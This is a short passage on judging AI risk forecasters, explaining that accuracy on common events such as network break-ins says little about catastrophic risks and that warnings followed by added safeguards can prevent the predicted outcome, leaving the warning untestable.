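A scorer with a good record on small events could still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe. It might correctly predict how often criminals break into company networks and still be wrong about whether anyone could black out a country. Outsiders could use the record to check whether the scorer's inputs are reliable, but extrapolating from ordinary attacks to an unprecedented one would still require judgement.

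Warnings can also prevent the events they predict. If Abaluck's evaluators warn that releasing a model could lead to a deadly biological incident, and the company then adds stronger safeguards, nobody will find out whether the warning was right. The scorer could also forecast what will happen with the safeguards in place, including the frequency of common events such as testers getting past them. Outsiders could then check some predictions whether or not the company adds the safeguards.
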